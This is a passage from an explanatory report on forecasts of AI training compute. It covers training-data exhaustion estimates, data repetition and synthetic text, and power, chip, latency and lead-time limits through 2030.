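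| Scenario | Time for the price of compute to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialized chips | Years of fast growth after 2022 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Almost none | 8 | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 | 5% |

The weights were the researchers' best guesses, and they put most of the probability on dates around 2030, the same period as the newer arguments for a compute wall. But the bearish scenario allowed for very high spending. If compute grows fourfold a year and its price falls tenfold every 12 years, the cost of a training run rises about 14,000-fold in eight years. A model like GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million, so a single run would reach $70 billion to $170 billion. That is close to Carey's ceiling for governments and well above the one for companies.

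Projected growth slows gradually because each year's growth rate is a weighted average of the fast rate and the Moore's law rate, and the weight on the fast rate shrinks over time. The researchers wrote that the two rates count equally on the chosen date, but their formula gives the fast rate a weight of 0.61 on that date. The weight takes about 18 percent longer to fall to one half. For an eight-year horizon, that moves the halfway point from 2030 to 2031. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the weights.

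The researchers ran 10,000 simulations and stressed that the results were projections of past trends, not predictions. The median projection for the largest model of 2025 was 7.9e25 FLOP, with a range of 2.1e25 to 1.4e26. GPT-4.5 used about 6.4e25 FLOP, close to the median. Grok-3 and Grok 4 used more than three times the top of the range, so the projection was too low for the largest runs even though it assumed that fast growth would continue through 2025.

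The forecast's median for 2030 is 4.7e28 FLOP, with a range of 5e26 to 3e29. Grok 4 reached the bottom of that range five years early. From there, growth of about 2.5 times a year, half the recent rate, would reach the median by mid-2030.

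## Forecasts that training text would run out

Chinchilla's approach of training smaller models on more text reduced communication between chips, but it also made text a possible bottleneck. The largest datasets were growing by more than half each year, while the world's supply of text grew far more slowly. In November 2022, researchers at Epoch AI tried to estimate when demand would overtake supply.

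### The 2022 forecast and its revision

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the largest language dataset held 2 trillion words and that dataset size was doubling about every 16 months. They put the amount of low-quality text, which covers almost anything people write online, at between 70 trillion and 70 quadrillion words. High-quality text was the kind developers preferred, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and upvoted web pages. They estimated that about 9 trillion words of it existed, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion, and expected the total to grow 4 to 5 percent a year.

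The team projected demand in two ways. One extended the past growth of datasets. The other started from training compute and used the Chinchilla finding that a given amount of compute produces the best model when the developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about 0.8 words. Training on one token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, so a run of C FLOP needs D tokens, where

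D = √(20 × C / 6)

The need for text therefore grows with the square root of compute. A developer that quadruples its compute needs only twice as much text.

Both methods gave a median date in early or mid-2024 for when high-quality text would run out. But the team's summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gave only a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, based on a poll of some team members.

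Demand for training text grew about as fast as forecast. The 2022 estimate put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion. Datasets outgrew the estimated stock in the forecast year, then kept growing because the actual stock was larger than estimated.

In June 2024 the team revised the paper. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, put the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens, 30 times the earlier estimate, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave two reasons for the increase. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They had also found that a model could train on the same text several times without much loss in quality, which multiplied the estimate by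 another two to five. Together these findings explain a 10- to 25-fold increase, somewhat less than the full one.

The median forecast for when training runs would use up all this text moved to 2028, with an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032. A training run at that point would use about 5e28 FLOP. If compute quadruples every year, the text a run needs doubles every year, so even a stock 30 times larger would last only about five years longer.

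The date also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. Many train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule suggests, the text would run out in 2027, and if they used 100 times as many, it would run out in 2025.

### The estimate for 2030

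In August 2024 Epoch AI extended the estimate to images, video and audio, in a study that also covered power, chips and latency. The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times as many as the largest known dataset. Training on all of it once, with a model also 30 times larger, would take 900 times as much compute, or about 8e28 FLOP. Training runs would reach that size in about five years if their compute grew fourfold a year.

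The internet also holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these add about 400 trillion tokens, and audio adds perhaps 50 trillion to 100 trillion. After allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion usable tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.

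The range is so wide because several uncertain quantities multiply together. For the top of the range, Epoch AI assumed 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. It then doubled the total to allow for growth by 2030, discarded 80 percent as poor quality and assumed the model would train on the rest ten times. Compute rises with the square of the tokens, so a 50-fold range in data becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in FLOP.

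The number of tokens per image depends partly on the method chosen, and nobody has shown that a token of video improves a model's reasoning as much as a token of text. The high end of the range therefore depends on an untested assumption about how much text images and video can replace. At the low end, a shortage of data would stop growth in 2029 or 2030, about when it would if models trained on text alone.

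### Nesov's arithmetic for sparse models

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that text would run short sooner because developers had changed how they build models. Many now use a mixture of experts, a model with many blocks of parameters and a router that picks a few blocks for each token. Training compute depends mainly on the parameters in those blocks, called active parameters, so a developer gets a better model for the same compute.

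Models that use only some of their parameters at a time need more text per active parameter. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter worked best for Llama 3, twice the Chinchilla figure. According to a January 2025 paper, a model with 1 in 32 parameters active needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary dense model. Multiplying the two gives about 240 tokens per active parameter. With 1 in 8 active, the multiplier is three and the result is about 120.

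The table shows how many tokens a run needs at each ratio, using the same square-root formula with 20 replaced by the new figure.

| Training run | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 tokens per active parameter | 240 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 18 trillion | 45 trillion | 63 trillion |
| Grok-3, 4.6e26 FLOP | 39 trillion | 96 trillion | 136 trillion |
| 4e27 FLOP | 115 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
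| 5e28 FLOP | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov expected that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, could train a 4e27 FLOP model in 2026 and that a $140 billion system could reach 5e28 FLOP in 2028. The largest disclosed training datasets were 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of what the 4e27 FLOP run needs. The 5e28 FLOP run would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov thought would probably not work well.

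The figure of 240 combines a ratio measured on one company's dataset with a multiplier measured on smaller models, and Nesov said only that it might turn out to be right. It also depends on what share of a model's parameters developers choose to activate. A company short of text can activate a larger share, which lowers the need for text but saves less compute.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in 2026, has almost exactly the sparsity in Nesov's example, with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion training tokens for the V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for V4-Pro. That is about 670 tokens per active parameter, nearly three times Nesov's ratio. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the run took about 1e25 FLOP. Nesov's rule gives only 20 trillion tokens for that much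 compute, so text is not the scarce input for a company with DeepSeek's compute.

### Repeating the same text

Nesov based his case for repeating training text on 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. They found that up to about five passes over a dataset were nearly as good as fresh text, and that up to 15 still helped somewhat.

Later research found less room for repeating text when models are large or sparse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that each extra pass through the same text did more damage than the last. The damage came from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and predicts new text worse. Larger models overfit sooner. Beyond a certain compute budget, the paper's formula favors a larger model and fewer passes. In one test with 500 million tokens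 of text, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes clearly beat a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten on the same compute. A stronger penalty on large parameter values cut the overfitting by about 70 percent.

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how repeated training text affects mixtures of experts. Repetition began to harm their smallest sparse models at 4 passes, against 8 for dense models with the same number of active parameters. The sparse models still outperformed the dense ones through 16 passes but fell behind at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, including the idle ones, which weakens the case for training a very sparse model on 14 passes through 100 trillion tokens. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage, but no method matched fresh text.

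In a more favorable result from another group, *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse training lets models benefit from more repetition of the same text. But when the amount of text was fixed, the best models had about half their parameters active, far more than the 1 in 32 behind Nesov's figure of 240. If that holds at larger scale, a developer short of text would choose a less sparse model and need fewer tokens than Nesov calculated.

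Developers can also repeat some texts more than others. In training GPT-3, OpenAI made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and less than one over its main web collection. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found in more than 2,000 training runs that the best number of passes over a scarce kind of text, such as mathematics or Swahili, could reach 15 to 20 when the rest of the mix was plentiful. This helps with scarce kinds of text, but it depends on having plenty of other text.

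Other techniques make the available text go slightly further. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input during training, which helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. By the square-root rule, that covers four or five months of compute growth at fourfold a year.

These experiments used far smaller datasets than leading developers do. Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion unique tokens, and the 2023 experiments used fewer than a trillion, compared with 40 trillion in the largest disclosed dataset. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader argued that this gap matters. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens may already contain twenty differently worded explanations of the Schrödinger equation, so a second pass over it could be worth less than a second pass over a small dataset. Nesov replied that ordinary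 scaling laws already include this overlap, and that progress continues as long as the text is new. When another reader asked what a model could still learn from extra text that was mostly poor or repetitive, a third answered that it would learn facts that appear once in a hundred billion tokens. The first reader's objection would be easy to test with enough compute, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

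### Text and practice problems made by models

Developers can also use models to write training text. A model can rewrite existing web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, or it can write textbook-style material from scratch (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025).

Rewriting existing text has worked better at scale than writing new text from scratch. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, reports that rephrased text did not reduce quality in tests, but textbook-style text did when it made up a large share of the mix. The largest collections written from scratch had grown from 7 billion to 400 billion tokens, still far below the roughly 10 trillion that leading models need.

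*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared ways of rephrasing web pages by generating more than a trillion tokens. Pages rewritten as tables, math problems or tutorials trained better models than carefully selected web text. A 1-billion-parameter model rewrote pages as well as larger models did, so rephrasing a page should take only a percent or two of the compute needed to train a model like V4-Pro on it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating synthetic text would double a training run's total compute, but it assumed a frontier model would reason step by step to produce text better than its usual output.

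Rephrasing requires source pages. It makes better use of the stock of human text but adds few new facts, and it is open to the objection that it hides repetition. Companies still use it heavily. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a "data wall" at trillions of tokens and notes that OpenAI had highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5.

Reinforcement learning depends much less on human text. The developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, such as code that must pass tests, and rewards the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) estimates that in training DeepSeek's R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of generated tokens. AlphaGo Zero had already learned from its own output, but only for Go.

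Nesov doubted that this would replace text. In one study, researchers gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that reinforcement learning made models more reliable at reaching answers they could already find, but taught them little new. A commenter countered that DeepSeek's theorem prover was still improving at 8,192 attempts, and Nesov answered that the model would also have to be tested before reinforcement learning for comparison. Another commenter pointed out that even gains in reliability could compound if developers trained the next model on the better answers and repeated the process.

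That exchange took place in spring 2025. By 2026, DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning to train specialist models in separate domains and then merging them into one model.

### Whether text has begun to bind

Developers got past the 2022 limit on high-quality text by finding more usable text. The larger limit, forecast for 2028, has not yet stopped any known training run, but it is close enough to affect how developers train models.

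Disclosed datasets have stopped growing. Those from 2025 had 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek's had 33 trillion in 2026. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, about 70 percent of it from collections that Nvidia had published. This could be an early sign of scarcity, but the companies disclosing these figures mostly train with modest compute, and the leading American ones publish nothing comparable. DeepSeek also filtered out machine-generated web pages, so usable text is growing more slowly than the web.

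A shortage of compute explains the recent pause better than a shortage of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slower growth in first-stage training to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Token counts fit this explanation. Most Claude models released in 2026 took under 1e26 FLOP, which even at Nesov's highest ratio would require no more than 63 trillion tokens, or about two passes over a 33-trillion-token dataset. Grok-3 would have needed three or four passes over a 40-trillion-token dataset at that ratio, and one at the Chinchilla ratio.

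Larger runs would be a better test of these forecasts. If the largest run grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year from Grok 4's level, it reaches 4e27 FLOP around the end of 2026 and 5e28 during 2028. A 4e27 run looks feasible if the developer repeats data and uses a less sparse model. A 5e28 run would need several hundred trillion tokens even at the Chinchilla ratio, and probably a large contribution from video, synthetic text or reinforcement learning.

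A shortage of text would not prevent a company from using its chips. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could keep improving its model by making it larger. The gains would level off after reaching the equivalent of about 100 times more compute under ordinary scaling. Scarce text would lower the return on each extra dollar of compute, but growth would slow only if investors decided that return was too low.

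## The 2024 assessment of power, chips and latency through 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined four limits on training compute: electricity, chip production, training data and latency, the time signals take to travel between chips. Earlier forecasters had extended the growth of training compute until it reached a ceiling that they assumed would barely rise. Carey based this ceiling on 2017 research budgets, and Lohn and Musser based theirs on 2021 chip sales. Epoch AI instead projected how much each supply would grow by 2030, estimated what share one developer could get, and calculated the largest training run that share would support.

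Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. The largest runs of 2024 took about 5e25 FLOP, so six more years of fourfold annual growth would reach the same figure. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips next.

Most of the inputs were uncertain, so the researchers gave each a low, middle and high value and ran a simulation that drew from all of them. The ranges below cover 80 percent of the results. They linked inputs that should move together, such as chip output and data-center power, because investors who pay for one need the other. They assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, although they thought a determined developer might exceed those forecasts.

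### The power calculation

The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts. Other equipment in the cluster nearly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts.

A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected it to need far less than 5,000 times the power, for three reasons:

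- Chips have delivered about 1.28 times more calculation per watt each year since 2010, which compounds to roughly fourfold by 2030.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 work twice as fast on the same electricity.
- Runs would last three times as long as Llama's 72 days, so fewer chips could do the same work.

Together these cut the power by a factor of 24:

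5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208

208 × 27 megawatts ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The result depends heavily on the last two factors, which developers choose. If 8-bit training saved no power, the run would need about 11 gigawatts. If runs also stayed at 72 days, it would need about 34. Developers have moved in the expected direction on both. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, notes that DeepSeek and Nvidia have trained models at least partly in 8-bit precision and that xAI may have trained Grok-3 for around 120 days. It also cautions that lower precision may not deliver the full doubling in practice.

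### One campus or many

US power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so 6 more gigawatts would be a small addition nationally. Delivering that much to one place is harder. The largest aluminum smelters draw about 1 gigawatt, and the nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, the biggest cluster in the country, shared about 5 gigawatts of peak capacity in 2024.

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, though two utilities were contesting it. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus called Stargate that might need 5 gigawatts, the top of Epoch's range. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, had said that sites for 1 gigawatt existed but finding one for 5 would be challenging. Even with 5 gigawatts,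 a run of 2e29 FLOP would take more than 300 days.

A developer could get more power by spreading a training run over several regions. Epoch AI put US data-center capacity at 40 gigawatts in 2024 and expected it to grow 15 percent a year, reaching about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would take about 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might hold a third of the AI capacity and put 80 percent of its share, or about 8 gigawatts, into one run.

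The 30 gigawatts is the difference between two larger numbers, so small changes in the growth rate change it a lot. If total capacity grew 10 percent a year, AI would get about 12 gigawatts and the largest run about 3. At 20 percent, AI would get about 60 and the largest run about 16. After allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts for a distributed run.

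| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Distance alone would not prevent a training run from being split across sites, because the sites need to compare results only once per step and a signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop connecting the main US data-center hubs. The volume of data the sites exchange is a tighter limit. With a single network switch of the best 2024 type at each site, a run could use at most about 3e28 FLOP. Companies can install more switches and fiber at modest cost, and Epoch AI expected links that could support 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP by 2030.

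### Chips compared with power

A run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's middle projection, the largest developer could use 100 million for one run by 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed chip output would grow 30 to 100 percent a year, limited mainly by memory and by packaging, the step that joins processors to memory.

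At the efficiency Epoch AI expected in 2030, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw about 42 gigawatts, close to the top of the range for distributed power. Eight gigawatts, the middle estimate, would run only about 19 million. If both middle projections held, a developer would run short of electricity long before chips.

Epoch AI thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power stations but few can make advanced chips. The United States had also expanded its power supply before, adding a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010.

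### The latency limit

A model processes text in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. In each training step, a batch of text passes forward through every layer, and the error then passes backward to work out the adjustments. Many chips can share the work within a layer, but they must exchange results before the next layer can start. Adding chips shortens the calculation but does not reduce the time a signal takes to cross the network.

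Epoch AI estimated this minimum delay from measurements of Nvidia hardware. Each layer requires four large multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On a server with eight chips, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, so a layer takes at least about 110 microseconds. In a very large cluster, where chips must exchange data across many servers, a layer takes about 400 microseconds.

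Because larger batches stop helping past a certain size, Epoch AI assumed a limit of 60 million tokens per batch, the rumored figure for GPT-4. With that limit, a training run needs a minimum number of steps, and each step takes a minimum amount of time.

A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 14 quadrillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, or about 230 million batches. A nine-month run would allow a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each. If larger models have more layers, as Epoch AI assumed, this is the largest model a developer could train in nine months. Training it would take 6e31 FLOP.

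Slower connections between servers lower the limit, and larger batches raise it. Accounting for both gives a range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. If training runs reached 2e29 FLOP in 2030 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach the bottom of that range in about two years and the top in about four and a half. Lohn and Musser did not date this limit, but on these figures it would arrive in the 2030s. Developers could delay it further with larger servers, more direct connections or models with fewer layers.

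### Whether anyone will pay

Epoch AI called a training run of 2e29 FLOP feasible in the sense that a developer with enough money could find the power and chips. It did not forecast whether a developer would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that the cluster would cost. It thought it at least plausible that investors would pay, since AI able to replace human workers could capture part of the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world spends on labor. A budget limit like Carey's could still stop growth earlier.

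In its September 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI also considered investment. It estimated that the largest training clusters of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of US GDP, and would train models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. It found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It judged the most likely causes of a break from the trend to be a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed growth up.

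According to a footnote in the update, the largest runs of 2025 used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity while they were under way. Training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year and total capacity only 2.3 times, so each record run takes a larger share. If runs also get a fifth longer each year, the share would reach between 16 and 49 percent by 2030. The 2024 study assumed that one run could use 16 to 40 percent of the chip stock. On Epoch AI's figures, the largest runs would therefore have little room to keep growing faster than the total stock after 2030, and at the faster rate they would reach the 40 percent limit slightly earlier.

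### Power demand since the forecast

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that the largest training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. They started from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 and divided the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and run length, which gave power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. They expected growth to exceed the historical rate of 2.2 times a year mainly because developers could not keep lengthening runs by 25 to 50 percent a year.

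This is an estimate of demand, and the white paper does not model whether utilities could supply the power. It calls the feasibility of 10-gigawatt runs by 2030 unclear, even across several sites. Only the bottom of the range fits within Epoch AI's earlier 5-gigawatt maximum for a single campus, but all of it fits within the range for distributed training.

So far, the largest sites have grown fast enough. The record for a single data center, 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, has been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.4 times a year. Newer chips use less power for the same work, so the record in gigawatts has probably grown about 2.5 times a year, in the middle of the forecast range. The record site would draw about 1.3 gigawatts if it used H100s, or about 0.8 if it used Nvidia's newer B200s, which EPRI rates as 62 percent more efficient. The largest site has reached roughly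 the bottom of Epoch AI's 2030 range about four years early.

At that pace, the record site would pass 5 gigawatts around early 2028 and could hold enough chips for a run of 2e29 FLOP about a year later. If 5 gigawatts is the most one campus can get, growth in the record site's power will have to slow by then, and developers will have to spread their largest runs over several sites.

### Grid delays

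The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, has found both rapid construction and worsening delays. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of data centers built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, based on the IEA's satellite tracking. Yet in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA kept its central outlook for 2030 close to its 2025 outlook, because shortages of energy equipment, memory and chip packaging offset the surge in investment.

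The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as now and about 3 percent of world demand. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, equal to Great Britain's peak demand. A data center takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. In several major markets, the announced data centers would need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak.

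Despite these delays, the IEA's projection for AI is no lower than the earlier estimates. O'Sullivan reports that the agency expects 120 gigawatts of new data-center capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI. Adding those roughly 90 gigawatts to the 10 that EPRI estimated for 2025 gives about 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide, which matches EPRI's projection for 2030. If half of that were in the United States and one training run could use 26 percent of the U.S. share, the run would have 13 gigawatts, about twice what Epoch AI's calculation requires.

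### The dispute over delayed projects

How much of the planned capacity will arrive on time is disputed. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States that year were under construction, according to the research firm Sightline Climate. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation.

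Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rejected that claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centers through satellite images and public filings. They found that two large cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast for sites that the large cloud companies were building themselves changed by only about 1 percent, and the forecast for leased sites by less than 5 percent.

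They argued that most of the projects that slipped had never been realistic. In Texas, companies had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand to a grid whose record peak was about 85 gigawatts, and SemiAnalysis classed 311 gigawatts of those requests as phantom data centers. Announcing a project is easy, but few developers have the land, permits, equipment and power to build one.

SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it is defending, which is a reason to trust its confidence somewhat less. It also documents serious delays, such as at a New Jersey site where the developer promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 and had about 25 running by mid-December. Still, the gap between the two sides matters less for 2030 than headlines imply. If the United States added only Sightline's 5 gigawatts each year from 2026 through 2030, and all of it served AI, the total would reach about 30 gigawatts,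 the figure Epoch AI used in 2024. Some of the new capacity will serve other computing, so at that pessimistic rate supply would fall somewhat short.

### What money has moved

Developers can afford electricity because chips cost so much more. Epoch AI calculated that a gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 for each kilowatt of capacity, compared with about $17,000 for the H100s that would use that kilowatt. Paying for the necessary power stations and their fuel would add about 20 percent to a developer's hardware costs, rising to about 40 percent by 2030.

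Many developers now avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas. xAI ran gas generators at its Memphis data center while it waited for more grid power. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose 70 percent in 2025 and that, according to the IEA, 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity could supply data centers worldwide. Other companies pay utilities to expand. Meta, for example, is covering the full cost of building and running a dedicated plant in a deal with the utility Entergy.

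Spending has done less to speed up equipment deliveries. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, several major manufacturers have sold out their main product lines for three to four years, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue. These deposits don't increase the supply of equipment. Expanding production takes two to three years, and a Hitachi Energy plant announced in September 2025 will not open until 2028. Some US developers have turned to Chinese suppliers instead.

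Training across several sites has also eased the limit on any one campus. Google trained its Gemini models in data centers in different metropolitan areas and has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. EPRI points out that the distance between sites determines which bottleneck a developer avoids. Two sites 20 miles apart may have separate grid connections but still depend on the same utility, so a developer short of regional power has to spread its training run over a much wider area. Companies have kept planning giant campuses, perhaps because good sites remain and long distances make training less efficient.

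### What money has not moved

New transmission lines remain slow to build. Epoch AI put the usual time at about 10 years in 2024, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including power plants, storage and data centers, are waiting in connection queues. The agency estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. Much of this limit therefore depends on regulators, and developers cannot remove it by paying more.

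On-site power also depends on permits. Oracle and STACK Infrastructure are developing a campus in New Mexico that was to run entirely on its own gas turbines. State regulators found that the two planned power plants could exceed the pollution caps the developer had requested, and in March 2026 they postponed a decision and ordered a public hearing. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. Meanwhile, the gas pipeline had lost its route across state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

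They consider such cases rare. In their account, local opposition mostly stops projects that exist only as plans, and moratoriums mostly cover places where nobody planned to build. When Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, the state had less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity.

Opposition to data centers is nonetheless widespread. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to freeze data-center construction, and at least four Indiana counties had enacted freezes. Knuhtsen and colleagues also mention rejected rezonings in Georgia and withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states, and they acknowledge that local resistance can add months to permits, hearings and rights-of-way. Large companies hold land in many places and can move a project to a county with less opposition. A developer without a spare site would have to start again, and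 Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center. A developer that lost its site at the end of 2026 might not open a replacement until 2031.

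## The 2025 argument that lead times will slow growth

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, forecast that compute would grow more slowly each year without ever reaching a ceiling. They argued that each increase in a company's compute takes longer to plan and build than the one before, because larger projects usually take longer to arrange, and that investors want to see what the last increase earned before they pay for the next. Edelman and Ho did not expect money, power or chips to run out.

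### Lead times at each scale

Edelman and Ho counted lead time from the planning of a new AI model to its release. The table gives their estimates. The middle column shows how much a single AI company invests in compute when each task becomes the main constraint, not the cost of the task itself.

| Task | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
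| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

An AI developer that needs a thousand chips can reserve them from a cloud company within days. One that needs tens of thousands usually buys them, and Meta waited six months for an order of 10,000. Larger clusters need new buildings. The data center developer Crusoe aimed to expand its Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts by 2026, two years after construction began.

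At about $30 billion in spending, chip factories have to increase production. They need new machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Installation and tuning bring the wait to about two years. At $300 billion, a company might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips, made only 1 million to 2 million H100s in 2024, so existing factories would probably not be enough. American chip factories have taken about two and a half years to build, and permits can add years.

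Edelman and Ho concluded that lead time grows by roughly one year for every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line fitted to the midpoints of their table gives almost exactly the same rate. Without the row for new factories, the rate falls to about nine months, so the estimate depends partly on the largest scale, which no AI company had reached.

The argument also depends on how investors behave. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, had already cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, and a thousand times more compute would cost at least a thousand times as much. Nobody knows what such a system would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expected investors to invest in stages, so longer lead times would also make them wait longer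 for evidence about returns.

### How the delays add up

Their example starts with OpenAI in 2025, which they credited with more than $15 billion worth of compute. They took its growth rate from its spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later, or 2.2 times. On that trend the stock reaches $1 trillion in a little over five years:

log(1,000 / 15) / log(2.2) ≈ 5.3

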